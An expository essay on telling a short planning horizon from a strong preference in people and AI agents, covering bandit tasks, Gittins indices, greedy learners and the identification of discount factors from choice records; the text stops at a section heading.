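# Telling a short horizon from a strong preference: tests and questions for people and AI systems

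## Why a repeated choice has more than one explanation

An agent that keeps choosing the same option may value that option highly, or it may look too few steps ahead to see the benefit of trying something else. An observer sees the same behavior in both cases. This makes it hard to infer what an agent wants from what it does, a problem that arises in economics, cognitive science, recommender systems and AI evaluation. For example, a diner may order the same dish at every visit, or a program may send every job to the same tool. Each has experienced the value of one option, the *known option*, and can only guess at the value of another, the *untried option*.

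The essay *What are biases anyway* describes revealed preferences as what an observer deduces from an agent's actions by assuming that the agent is fully rational. If the agent plans badly, that assumption is false and the deduced preferences may be wrong. A task with only two options is enough to show how this can happen.

### Chocolate and champagne

The task comes from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues, 2019), an online textbook on inferring people's preferences from their choices. It is a *bandit task*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the option it just chose. One option always yields chocolate, which the agent values at c. The other yields either champagne every time or nothing every time, so trying it once reveals which. The agent values champagne at 20 and nothing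 at 0, and it initially puts the probability of champagne at 0.3.

Suppose that T trials remain and that the agent is patient, in the sense that it adds up the rewards of all the remaining trials and gives each the same weight. Staying with chocolate throughout yields cT. If the agent tries the other option now, it finds champagne with probability 0.3 and (provided c is below 20) keeps to it, for a total of 20T. With probability 0.7 it finds nothing, has wasted one trial, and goes back to chocolate for the other T − 1. The expected total from trying is therefore

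0.3 × 20T + 0.7 × (T − 1)c = 6T + 0.7(T − 1)c.

Trying pays when this exceeds cT. Collecting the terms in c gives c(0.3T + 0.7) < 6T, or

c < 6T / (0.3T + 0.7).

Trying brings an expected gain of 0.3(20 − c) on each of the T trials and a one-time expected loss of 0.7c. Because only the gain repeats, an agent that is ever going to try should do so on the first trial, so we need only compare trying now with never trying.

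The threshold is 6 when one trial remains, 9.2 when two remain, and 16.2 when ten remain. As the number of remaining trials grows, the threshold approaches 20, the value of the champagne. An agent that plans only one step ahead treats every trial as its last, so it uses the threshold of 6 however many trials are left.

Over ten trials, neither a patient agent with c = 18 nor a short-sighted agent with c = 10 ever tries the second option, so their behaviour is identical. But a patient agent with c = 10 would try it immediately, for an expected gain of 23 over the ten trials.

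Longer observation does not help here. An agent that refuses the champagne learns nothing about it, so its beliefs don't change. The patient threshold falls as fewer trials remain, so an agent that refuses with ten trials left will also refuse with nine. Seeing it choose chocolate ten times in a row therefore gives us no more evidence than seeing the first choice. This is one example of a general limit on what we can identify from records of past choices.

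### What two observers conclude from one refusal

The textbook then compares two models for inferring c from the agent's first choice. This is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to infer the rewards it pursues. One model assumes that the agent plans optimally. The other allows that the agent may plan optimally or look only a few steps ahead. Both are given the agent's value for champagne, its belief of 0.3, and its refusal of the untried option on the first trial. The textbook then varies the number of trials the agent has ahead of it.

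As that number grows, the two models' estimates diverge. A longer future makes exploration more valuable, so the model that assumes optimal planning can account for the refusal only by raising its estimate of what chocolate is worth. The model that allows for myopia instead attributes the refusal to a short horizon, slightly lowering its estimate of how far the agent looks ahead.

The textbook describes these results in words and graphs, but its priors are simple enough that the numbers can be calculated from the threshold rule. Before any observation, both models treat the whole numbers from 0 to 19, and 25, as equally likely values of c, with an average of about 10. After a refusal, the optimal-planning model's average estimate of c is about 15.5 if there are two trials to go and about 19.8 if there are ten. The other model starts with a probability of 0.4 that the agent looks one step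 ahead, 0.2 that it looks two, and 0.1 each for three, four, six and ten. Its average estimate after a refusal hardly changes, from about 14.6 with two trials to go to about 15.0 with ten.

The same arithmetic shows that the refusal settles little. In the ten-trial case, a patient agent refuses only if c is 17 or more, among the values considered. The prior probability of that is 19 per cent. After the refusal, it rises to about 37 per cent in the model that allows for myopia, but to 100 per cent in the model that assumes optimal planning, because that assumption rules out myopia as an explanation.

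Neither model allows for the possibility that the agent has a lower opinion of the second option, because the textbook fixes the agent's belief in advance. The textbook does name a low prior opinion of the unknown options as the other possible reason for not exploring, but there are more possible reasons than these two.

### Four explanations

A *strong preference* means that the agent values the known option so much that a patient agent with the same beliefs would not try the alternative either. In the ten-trial task this is any c above 16.2. It is easy to confuse with an *informed preference*, which the agent would keep even if it knew everything about the alternatives. The patient agent with c = 18 has a strong preference for chocolate, and its refusal to try the second option is sensible given its beliefs. But if that option does hold champagne, an agent who knew this would switch and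 be better off by 2 on every trial. Conversely, the short-sighted agent with c = 10 decides badly, but in the 70 per cent of cases where the second option is empty, it ends up with what it would have picked with full knowledge. So a test that establishes one kind of preference does not establish the other.

A *short horizon*, or *myopia*, means giving later consequences little or no weight. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate the two main forms separately, using imperfect planners. One planner has a low *discount factor*, the number γ between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step into the future. The other has a *look-ahead bound*, so it counts rewards equally for a fixed number of steps and ignores any after that. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* calls an agent with such a bound *reward-myopic*. This agent plans each action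 as if time ran out after that many steps, then plans again at the next step.

In the chocolate task, a discounting agent and a reward-myopic agent can make the same choices. For the discounting agent, a weighted count, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1), replaces the number of trials T, and the threshold becomes 6S / (0.3S + 0.7). With γ = 0.5 and ten trials, S is just under 2, so the threshold is 9.2, the same as for a patient agent with two trials left or a reward-myopic agent that looks two steps ahead. Their choices can differ when a large reward is further off. The agent that looks two steps ahead ignores a reward five steps away, whatever its size, while the discounting agent gives it a weight of about 3 per cent, so a large enough reward will change its choice.

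Steep discounting and a short look-ahead also differ in what they reveal about the agent's aims. The textbook allows that steady discounting may accurately describe what some rational agents want, which is to get good things sooner. It presents the look-ahead bound as a shortcut that saves computation. An agent that stays with chocolate because it discounts steeply is getting what it wants, whereas one that stays because it has a short look-ahead may be missing something it would prefer.

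An agent with a short horizon may still explore, but it gives up long shots first. In another of the textbook's examples, a person picks a ski resort each year for ten years. Tahoe is worth 1 for certain. Switzerland is worth 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds, and Chile is probably worth nothing but has one chance in ten of being worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the sum used above favours a trip to Switzerland (an expected gain of about 0.5 against a loss of 0.25) and rules out Chile (0.8 against 0.9). A patient skier who had been disappointed by Switzerland would go on to try Chile. Trying something new doesn't prove a long horizon either, since an agent can land on an option through random variation in its choices. With a fair amount of such noise, the textbook's one-step planner earned close to what it would have earned with full knowledge over 100 trials of a two-option task.

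The textbook also describes an *update-myopic* agent, which counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. This assumption is harmless in the chocolate task because one try reveals everything. Even an update-myopic agent that expects to learn from only one observation counts the full value of trying and applies the patient threshold of 16.2. The agent makes mistakes when useful information takes several steps to reach. Sensible exploration in a bandit task therefore rules out some kinds of short-sightedness, but the agent could still be update-myopic.

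Some short horizons lead an agent to act against its own plans. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a reward falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and then levels off, so a person may plan to pass up a treat and then take it when it comes within reach. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example in which an agent may prefer the option it chooses less often. A simulated walker eats at a doughnut shop on two outings out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, while a model without it infers a preference for doughnuts and must treat the café visit as noise. The 0.59 is barely better than even, but it rises if the observer starts out thinking that noisy choice is unlikely.

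A *pessimistic belief* is a low estimate of how good the untried option is likely to be. If the agent gives champagne a probability p of being good, trying it is worthwhile only when p(20 − c)T exceeds (1 − p)c. For c = 10 and ten trials, trying it is not worthwhile if p is below one in eleven. A perfectly patient agent with a modest liking for chocolate will then refuse champagne forever, and so never find out whether it was too pessimistic. The belief may also be accurate, in which case nothing needs correcting. Evans and colleagues show how easily beliefs can be mistaken for preferences or foresight. If a walker takes a long route to the vegetarian café, the route is equally consistent with avoiding the temptation of the doughnut shop and with wanting noodles but not knowing that the noodle shop was closed.

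*Dislike of uncertainty* means avoiding an option because its value is unknown, apart from any effect of its expected value or the horizon. It can be pictured as a penalty that the agent subtracts from the value of trying an unknown option for the first time. At c = 10 the penalty would have to exceed 23, which is more than a glass of champagne is worth to the agent, so dislike of uncertainty is an implausible explanation of that refusal. At c = 16 a penalty of 0.8 is enough. Near the threshold, then, a slight dislike of uncertainty can be mistaken for a strong preference or a short horizon.

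Like dislike of uncertainty, habit and switching costs can explain a repeated choice. A habitual agent repeats its last choice without comparing values. An agent with a switching cost compares them, but every change takes effort, money or time. Habit and switching costs would discourage a change even to an alternative the agent knew well, whereas dislike of uncertainty stops discouraging it once the alternative is familiar.

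All the agents in the following table choose chocolate on every one of ten trials.

| Explanation | Value of chocolate (c) | Why the agent does not try the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 18 | c is above the patient threshold of 16.2 |
| Short horizon, look-ahead bound of 1 | 10 | the threshold is 6 |
| Short horizon, discount factor of 0.5 | 10 | the threshold is 9.2 |
| Pessimistic belief, champagne at 0.05 | 10 | the threshold is 6.9 |
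| Dislike of uncertainty, a charge of 25 | 10 | the charge exceeds the expected gain of 23 |
| Switching cost of 15 per change | 10 | the expected cost, with a likely return trip, is 25.5 |

### What depends on the answer

An assistant that sees only that its user keeps choosing chocolate cannot tell whether to nudge the user towards the untried option, because the right response depends on the reason for the choice. For the patient user with c = 18, one try over ten trials has an expected value of −6.6, so the nudge does harm. For the user with c = 10 who looks one step ahead, the nudge is worth 23. If the user with c = 10 instead discounts steeply, with γ = 0.5, the nudge loses about 1 by that user's own weighting of present and future, and an assistant that nudges anyway is substituting its own patience for the user's. A pessimistic user needs information about the untried option instead.

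Real assistants often see only which options a person picks. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies a robot that helps a person play a bandit task. The person does not know the rewards at first and learns them by playing, while the robot sees the person's choices but never the rewards. Methods that treat people as acting almost optimally on their preferences can fail when people are still finding out what they want. The same problem arises when people choose restaurants, dishes from a menu or media channels, because they know a few options well and are unsure about the rest.

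Chan and colleagues tested how wrong assumptions about a person's planning affect inferences about what that person wants. They simulated people with various planning faults and known rewards, then ran exact inference on the simulated behaviour. When the inference treated a systematically faulty planner as rational apart from some random noise, the result could be worse than keeping the prior. In one example, on a small grid, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the look-ahead bound. Under the rational-with-noise model, this behaviour implies that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. A model that mistook a low discount factor for a look-ahead bound, or the reverse, still did much better than one that left myopia out. The simulations used toy worlds, the most realistic being a simple driving task, and people combine faults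 in ways that no such simulation covers. Still, the results suggest that an observer should first ask whether the agent is myopic at all, and then which form the myopia takes.

A short horizon can be desirable in an AI system, which partly reverses the stakes for someone evaluating one. In their entry on myopia for the forum LessWrong, Dakara and abramdemski describe a perfectly myopic system as one that would optimise only for the current query or task and not try to influence what comes later. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats certain agents of this kind as a possible route to safe general AI. Its example is a system that imitates a human and gives no weight to later steps, so it would never imitate badly now to make its later work easier.

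An evaluator who hopes for that property could easily see it where it is absent. A ten-trial test cannot distinguish the patient agent with c = 18 from the one-step agent with c = 10. In longer use, the patient agent changes its behaviour once more than 21 trials lie ahead of it, because the threshold then passes 18, while the one-step agent goes on choosing chocolate.

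## How patient agents can also stop exploring

Even an agent that plans perfectly may try an alternative a few times, drop it and never go back, which looks like impatience. It can even settle permanently on the worse of two options if it gives future rewards slightly less weight than present ones.

### What a try is worth

The theory behind this gives each option a number called the Gittins index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An option's index is the guaranteed reward per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the guarantee forever and trying the option with the guarantee to fall back on. If the options are independent and the agent discounts an endless future by a constant factor, its best policy is to choose the option with the highest index in every round. A known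 option's index is its value, so the agent should try the alternative whenever the alternative's index is higher. The threshold in the chocolate task worked the same way.

As in that task, having something to fall back on can make an option worth trying even if its expected reward is lower. In *Multi-Armed Bandit*, Goel gives the example of an agent choosing between two options. The agent estimates that one has a one-in-three chance of success but isn't very confident in that estimate, and it is almost certain that the other succeeds half the time.

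A small example shows how much the discount factor matters. An agent must send each job to one of two tools. The familiar tool is worth s = 0.25 on every job. The new tool is either sound, in which case it succeeds on a random half of its jobs and each success is worth 1, or broken, in which case it never succeeds. One success therefore proves that the tool is sound, while each failure lowers the probability p that it is. A try has an expected immediate value of 0.5p. It also has a 0.5p chance of revealing a tool that is better by 0.5 − s on every later job, and those later jobs have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ). Trying pays when

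0.5p × (1 + (0.5 − s)γ/(1 − γ)) > s.

The agent should keep trying the new tool until it succeeds or until repeated failures lower p so far that the inequality no longer holds. The new tool's index is the value of s that makes the two sides equal. The results below are for a starting p of 0.45.

| Discount factor | Index before the first try | Failures in a row before the agent gives up | Chance of giving up on a sound tool |
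|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | it never tries | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 6 | 1.6% |

With γ = 0.9, the index falls from 0.41 to 0.35, 0.26 and then 0.18 with successive failures, and the agent gives up when the index drops below 0.25. As γ approaches 1, the starting index approaches 0.5, the value of a sound tool. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves a similar result for rewards with normally distributed noise. For a very patient agent, the index is close to the γ-quantile of its belief about the option's average reward, which is the level it thinks the true average is below with probability γ. So a very patient agent judges an unfamiliar option by the best it might plausibly be, whereas a myopic agent uses its expected value.

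The horizon can also affect which alternative an agent tries first. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent holds a reward of 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two boxes, keeping only the best reward it finds. The first box contains 14 with probability one half, and the second contains 18 with probability one fifth; otherwise they are empty. An agent that looks one step ahead opens the first box, because its expected gain is 1, compared with 0.6 for the second. But the boxes' indices are 12 and 13, and the best plan opens the second box first. The less likely reward is worth trying first because the agent can still open the other box if the second is empty. However, the best plan is worth 11.4 and starting with the first box is worth 11.3, so a little noise in the agent's choices could easily reverse the order.

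### Optimal learners that settle on the worse option

Even with γ = 0.99, the agent in the tool example abandons a sound tool once in 64 cases. This illustrates a general result that goes back to Rothschild (1974), who studied a seller that does not know how demand depends on price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts that Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the truth eventually. In general, a seller with a finite set of prices to choose from is not. Brezzi and Lai (2000) extended the result to a general class of bandit problems, in which an optimal learner that discounts the future has a positive probability of settling on an inferior option.

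A learner can be certain of finding the better option only by continuing to try the one that looks worse. Each try gives up some expected reward now. Discounting makes the benefit of correcting a mistake finite, and a mistake becomes less likely as evidence builds up. Eventually the expected benefit of another try is smaller than the reward given up, so the learner stops, even though it may still be wrong. Francetich and Kreps (2019) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that this can happen at any discount factor below 1.

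A learner can also get stuck on an option that isn't best under any of its hypotheses. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The most profitable price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is one half in both cases, so the seller learns nothing from sales at that price. A myopic seller who gives the second case a probability of two thirds will calculate that 1 is the best price for the next customer, and will charge it forever. McLennan (1984) showed that, for some pairs of demand curves, a seller following the optimal discounted policy can also end up at an uninformative price.

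Francetich and Kreps give an example in which agents with quite different horizons make the same choice. Renting a tool costs 1 per round. One tool is always worth 5, and the other is worth either 10 or 1. An agent can rent both and use whichever turns out better. The agent doesn't know whether the second tool is worth 10 in one round out of ten or in nine out of ten.

If the agent is 90 per cent sure of the bad case, it expects 4 from renting the first tool alone and 3.9 from renting both. A myopic agent therefore rents the first tool alone and never learns about the second. An update-myopic agent, which expects to learn from only one more observation, also stays with the first tool if it is 99 per cent sure of the bad case. It stays however patient it is, because a single 10 would still leave it 92 per cent sure. An optimal planner with the same belief also stays if it discounts the future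 enough, but it experiments once γ is close enough to 1.

### Learners that never explore on purpose

A greedy learner, at the other extreme, always chooses the option with the best results so far and never gives up expected reward in order to learn. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyses how often such learners fail. In its model, customers arrive one after another, and each chooses once between two products after seeing the results of all earlier choices. If every customer picks the product with the higher average, together they behave exactly like one greedy learner.

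Each choice yields either 1 or 0, and the two options' success rates differ by a gap Δ. Before the first choice, the learner has N₀ sample results for each option. If both success rates are well away from 0 and 1, the learner never chooses the better option with a probability of at least about

(1/√N₀) × e^(−kN₀Δ²),

where k is a constant, and another unspecified constant multiplies the whole expression. When the gap is small compared with 1/√N₀, the exponential part hardly matters and the bound is proportional to 1/√N₀. Halving it then takes four times as much initial data. More rounds make no difference to it.

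The failure requires two chance events. First, the better option's initial results must be somewhat worse than its true success rate. That low average cannot recover because the learner collects no more data on the option. Second, the worse option's running average must stay above that low average forever. The chance of this is roughly proportional to the gap between the worse option's true rate and the low average, and that gap is about 1/√N₀. Before this analysis, the obvious way to prove that greedy learners fail was to suppose that every initial sample of the better option came out as 0. With 20 samples and a success rate of one half, that happens about once in a million cases, so this approach greatly understates the risk of failure.

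Banihashem and colleagues obtain the same bound for pessimistic learners, which rate each option at the bottom of its confidence interval. They note that this pessimism can also represent risk aversion. An observer therefore can't tell from a high failure rate whether a learner is only greedy, or is also pessimistic or averse to uncertainty. Optimistic learners, which rate each option at the top of that interval, do much better because their failure probability falls exponentially as the square of the interval's width grows. They explore even though they don't plan ahead.

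Another of their results is that a greedy learner with accurate prior beliefs, which expects one option to succeed 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, has at least a 20 per cent chance of never trying the second. New evidence can raise or lower the learner's estimate of the first option's advantage, but the estimate's average stays at 0.2. The learner tries the second option only if the estimate falls to zero or below. Since the estimate can never exceed 1, it must stay above zero in at least a fifth of cases to maintain that average. These include cases in which the second option is worse and the learner loses nothing by ignoring it.

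### Comparing the records

How early an agent settles is weak evidence of its horizon. In the failures that Banihashem and colleagues describe, the greedy learner ignores the better option from its first choice, while a patient learner more often settles after a run of bad results. But the optimal planner in the toolkit example may refuse from the start if its belief is strong enough. A greedy learner may also switch late because the option it was using has started to give poor results.

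The agent's beliefs when it tried the alternative are more informative. A greedy learner switches only when the alternative looks at least as good. In the tool example, the agent with γ = 0.9 tries the new tool three times when the tool's expected immediate values are 0.23, 0.15 and 0.08, all below the 0.25 the agent could have had for certain. One such choice could be noise, but several early choices that stop after bad results are better evidence of planning, provided the observer knows roughly what the agent believed.

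Greedy and optimal learners also differ in how often they go wrong. A greedy learner's risk of never finding the better option stays above a fixed minimum however long the task is, whereas an optimal learner's risk of a serious mistake shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. An observer needs many agents or many separate tasks to measure this difference, because a single agent stuck on the worse option could be either kind of learner. The observer also has to know which option was better.

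Optimal and greedy learners differ most clearly, as in the chocolate task, in how they respond to having more trials ahead. An optimal learner may start to explore, while a greedy learner with the same evidence makes the same choice whether 5 or 500 trials remain. Experiments on people use this difference by varying the number of choices left. A lack of response is still ambiguous, because the update-myopic agent in the toolkit example never responds even though it counts every future reward.

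Optimistic beliefs can also make an agent look more patient than it is. An agent with γ = 0.9 that starts out 90 per cent sure that the new tool is sound will give up after six failures, as will the agent with γ = 0.99 that starts out 45 per cent sure.

### Patient agents that appear to discount

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that an agent can behave as if it had a low γ even when it cares as much about later rewards as earlier ones. The agent's estimate of each future reward is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. The agent combines this estimate with its prior belief about what such rewards are usually worth.

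Suppose that the prior belief has mean μ and variance σ², and that the noise has variance v(t) for a reward t steps away. If the true reward is u, the agent's average estimate after combining the two is

μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + v(t)/σ²).

The noisier the forecast, the more the agent relies on its prior. If rewards of this kind average zero, the estimate is D(t)u, so D(t) works like a discount factor. If the noise variance also grows in proportion to the delay, the discounting is hyperbolic, with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the noise variance added per step divided by σ². With α = 0.1, a reward ten steps away has half the influence of an immediate one.

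Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving causes a loss of 2 and hitting this pothole will cause a loss of 4, but most potholes are minor, with an average loss of 1. If the noise variance is nine times the variance of the prior belief, the driver's average estimate of the damage is only 1.3, so the driver stays on course and hits the pothole, despite caring about future damage as much as present damage.

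Choices between earlier and later rewards may not reveal the difference. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a standard discounting model to this agent's choices. The model fits the choice probabilities exactly, and the scientist's estimate of the agent's discount function is D(t), scaled to equal 1 at zero delay.

Other evidence can separate noisy forecasting from true discounting. Better forecasts, more experience or more time to think should make a noisy forecaster act more patiently, but should not change how a true discounter acts. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Blanchard and Hayden (2015) in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the same choice took the form of foraging. A fixed time preference would not explain that difference. However, more time to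 think could also help an agent look more steps ahead, so if an agent acts more patiently when given more time, that does not show whether noisy forecasts or a look-ahead bound made it impatient.

An unusually small reward offers another test. Suppose the agent expects rewards to average 1 and a particular reward is worth 0.5. With α = 0.1, its average estimate of that reward rises to 0.75 when the reward is ten steps away, because the agent relies more on its prior for distant rewards. A true discounter would value the reward less as the delay increased.

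Such an agent gives later consequences little weight when it chooses, so describing it as having a short horizon helps predict what it will do next. But the description is misleading about what the agent wants, because it would give those consequences full weight if it could see them clearly. In this respect the agent is closer to one with a short look-ahead than to one that discounts steeply, and an assistant could help it by describing the later rewards accurately.

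The effect may also be weaker in a bandit task with fixed rewards than in a decision like saving for retirement. In an extension of the model, Gabaix and Laibson let the agent use a reward's current value to predict its future value, and the agent appears to discount less the more persistent that value is. An agent that has found a better tool and knows that tools do not change has little uncertainty about the tool's future value.

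## What a record of past choices can and cannot identify

Even when an agent often switches between options, a record of its choices does not separate its rewards from its discount factor. Suppose an agent sends each job either to a familiar tool or to a new one. Using the new tool keeps the agent in practice with it for the next job, and using the familiar one leaves it rusty. Over a very long record, the agent picks the familiar tool for 30 per cent of jobs when it is rusty and 10 per cent when it is in practice.

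An observer needs a model of choice to infer values from these frequencies. Economists often use *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which small random changes in taste affect every decision. In the usual version, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference between their total values, including discounted future value. Let the familiar tool's reward be 0 and the new tool's reward be a when the agent is rusty and b when the agent is in practice.

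The observer first works out what being in practice is worth. The familiar tool has the same total value in both states, because it pays 0 and leaves the agent rusty either way. In the model, having both tools to choose from is worth −ln p more than having only the familiar one, where p is the probability of choosing the familiar tool. Being in practice is therefore worth ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 more than being rusty. The agent gets this benefit one step later by using the new tool now, so the two frequencies give two equations:

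ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 = a + 1.10γ

ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 = b + 1.10γ

The three unknowns are γ, a and b. If γ is 0, the agent is myopic and likes the new tool even when rusty (a = 0.85, b = 2.20). If γ is 0.9, the agent slightly dislikes the new tool when rusty (a = −0.14, b = 1.21) and uses it for the sake of later jobs. Both accounts fit the choices perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

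If the observer fixes the rewards of one option, then for every discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1, exactly one set of rewards reproduces the record. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace this general result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The model assumes that the agent knows the odds of what will follow each choice, which rules out pessimistic beliefs before the observer looks at any data.

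### Why simplicity does not help

The tool example assumes that the agent discounts by a constant factor and otherwise plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. The observer knows the whole policy and wants to split it into a planner and a reward function.

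A theorem shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. An observer who allows all planners therefore learns nothing about the reward from the agent's choices. An assistant acting on the agent's behalf has no safe option either, since whatever it does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

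A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

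- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always picks the worst immediate reward, with those rewards reversed in sign

A realistic account will probably be longer because it has to add details, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. For an agent that always chooses chocolate, the greedy pair combines complete myopia with a liking for whatever the agent chooses. The simplest explanations therefore don't help an observer tell a short horizon from a strong preference. If we reverse the sign of the reward in a realistic account and adjust the planner to match, we also get an account of about the same length in which the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want.

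The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, because a contrived language could make any chosen account short. Armstrong and Mindermann also give examples, not a proof, to support the claim that realistic accounts are long. Still, an observer clearly needs something besides simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann say the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observations of behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions.

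### Changing the future but not the present

One useful assumption is that some change affects the agent's future rewards but not its present ones. In the tool example, suppose the observer knows that the two tools are equally rewarding to a rusty agent, so a = 0. The first equation becomes 0.85 = 1.10γ, which gives γ = 0.77, and the second then gives b = 1.35. A rusty myopic agent would have used each tool for half the jobs.

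Abbring and Daljord derive the general version. They compare two combinations of state and option that have the same present reward. The difference in log odds between them, L, must satisfy

L = γD(γ), where D(γ) = Δ(m + γQm + γ²Q²m + …).

Δ is the difference in where the choices lead next. The list m gives −ln p for each state, where p is the probability of choosing a reference option, and Q gives the probability of moving between each pair of states when the agent chooses that option. An observer can estimate all of these from the record, so γ is the only unknown. In the tool example, the reference option is the familiar tool, and using it once makes the agent rusty whatever happened before, so every term after m cancels, leaving D = 1.10.

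With more states, D usually depends on γ, and several values of γ may then fit. In a three-state example from Abbring and Daljord, L is 0.04, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 satisfy the equation. The futures differ by about 0.12 when γ is 0.34 and by about 0.04 when it is 0.95, so multiplying γ by the difference gives about 0.04 in both cases. The futures differ less for the patient agent because later steps reverse part of an early advantage, and that agent gives those steps more weight. An observer with unlimited data could not tell whether this agent had a short horizon or a long one.

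The set of solutions is still small. The right-hand side is a power series in γ, so unless it is constant, it can equal L only at isolated points, and only finitely many of these lie below any given cut-off less than 1. If choosing the reference option ρ times in a row erases the effects of the earlier difference, there are at most ρ solutions.

A lack of response does not prove myopia either. If L is 0, γ = 0 always fits, but a positive γ may also fit when effects at different delays cancel out. The observer has to check for other solutions before concluding that the agent is myopic.

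Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, the US prescription-drug programme. In data that Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) studied, people paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510. Above that they paid the full cost, up to $5,726. A myopic person would cut back only on reaching $2,510, whereas a forward-looking person would cut back a little earlier. The comparison assumes that a given drug is equally useful to people at different levels of spending, which is not true if people near $2,510 are sicker.

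Such an assumption can be wrong without any visible sign. If the rusty agent gets 0.3 more from the new tool, its discount factor is 0.50, but an observer who assumes equal rewards will still calculate 0.77. If it instead dislikes uncertainty by an amount worth 0.1, its discount factor is 0.86. In other cases no value between 0 and 1 fits, so the observer can at least tell that one of the assumptions is false.

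Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that an observer who makes only weak assumptions about the shape of the random noise cannot rule out any discount factor. If an agent has never chosen an option, the observer also cannot calculate finite odds from its record, so this method is of little use when an agent always makes the same choice.

A second such comparison can rule out discount factors that the first allows. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one comparison allows 0.17 and 0.90 and a second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But when they add sampling error to the choice data, the solutions shift to 0.16 and 0.91 for one comparison and to 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. Their estimate is then two separate ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91. A finite record may rule out moderate patience while leaving both strong impatience and strong patience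 possible.

Switching costs are easier to isolate. Abbring and Daljord consider firms that pay to enter a market but can leave for free. If two firms face the same market conditions but only one was in the market last period, the difference in their log odds of operating now equals the cost of entry. If entry were also free, the firms could maximise each period's profit separately, and their choices would contain no information about their discount factors. An observer can learn about an agent's horizon only from decisions that affect its later opportunities.

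### Options that may disappear

Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, obtains a single value by using restrictions on an agent's later choices. Suppose that using the new tool today may make the familiar tool unavailable tomorrow. Each day, a notice gives the risk as either 10 or 50 per cent. The two notices are equally common, and today's has no effect on tomorrow's. When both tools are available, the agent chooses the new one on 40 per cent of low-risk days and 32 per cent of high-risk days.

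The agent's own choices reveal how much it would lose if it had to use the new tool. In the same choice model as before, the loss is −ln 0.40 on a low-risk day and −ln 0.32 on a high-risk day, or 1.03 on average. The discount factor is the change in log odds divided by the change in the expected loss:

γ = [ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.32/0.68)] / [(0.50 − 0.10) × 1.03] = 0.35/0.41 = 0.85.

The right-hand side does not depend on γ, so there is only one answer. Schneider also gives a shorter formula that uses the probability of the new tool instead of its odds. It leaves out the matching change in the probability of the familiar tool, so the calculation here uses the paper's general formula.

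The method works only if the two kinds of day meet three conditions. Each tool must have the same immediate reward on both, each choice must lead to the same states with the same probabilities, and the risk of losing an option must differ between them after at least one choice. If the agent has a low opinion of the new tool or a fixed dislike of it, that cancels out of the comparison because it is the same on both days. This is better than assuming that two different options are equally rewarding. However, an agent that does not read or believe the notice will look myopic.

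The difference in risk must also be temporary. If one group of workers always receives fewer job offers than another, the two groups have different futures at every step, and those differences do not cancel. Schneider suggests using a temporary programme that helps a random group of unemployed people find jobs. Even then, the observer must know or estimate how often people had a choice. Employment records rarely include the offers people received, so someone who seems to prefer staying out of work may have had no offer.

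### What the agent would do if it were patient

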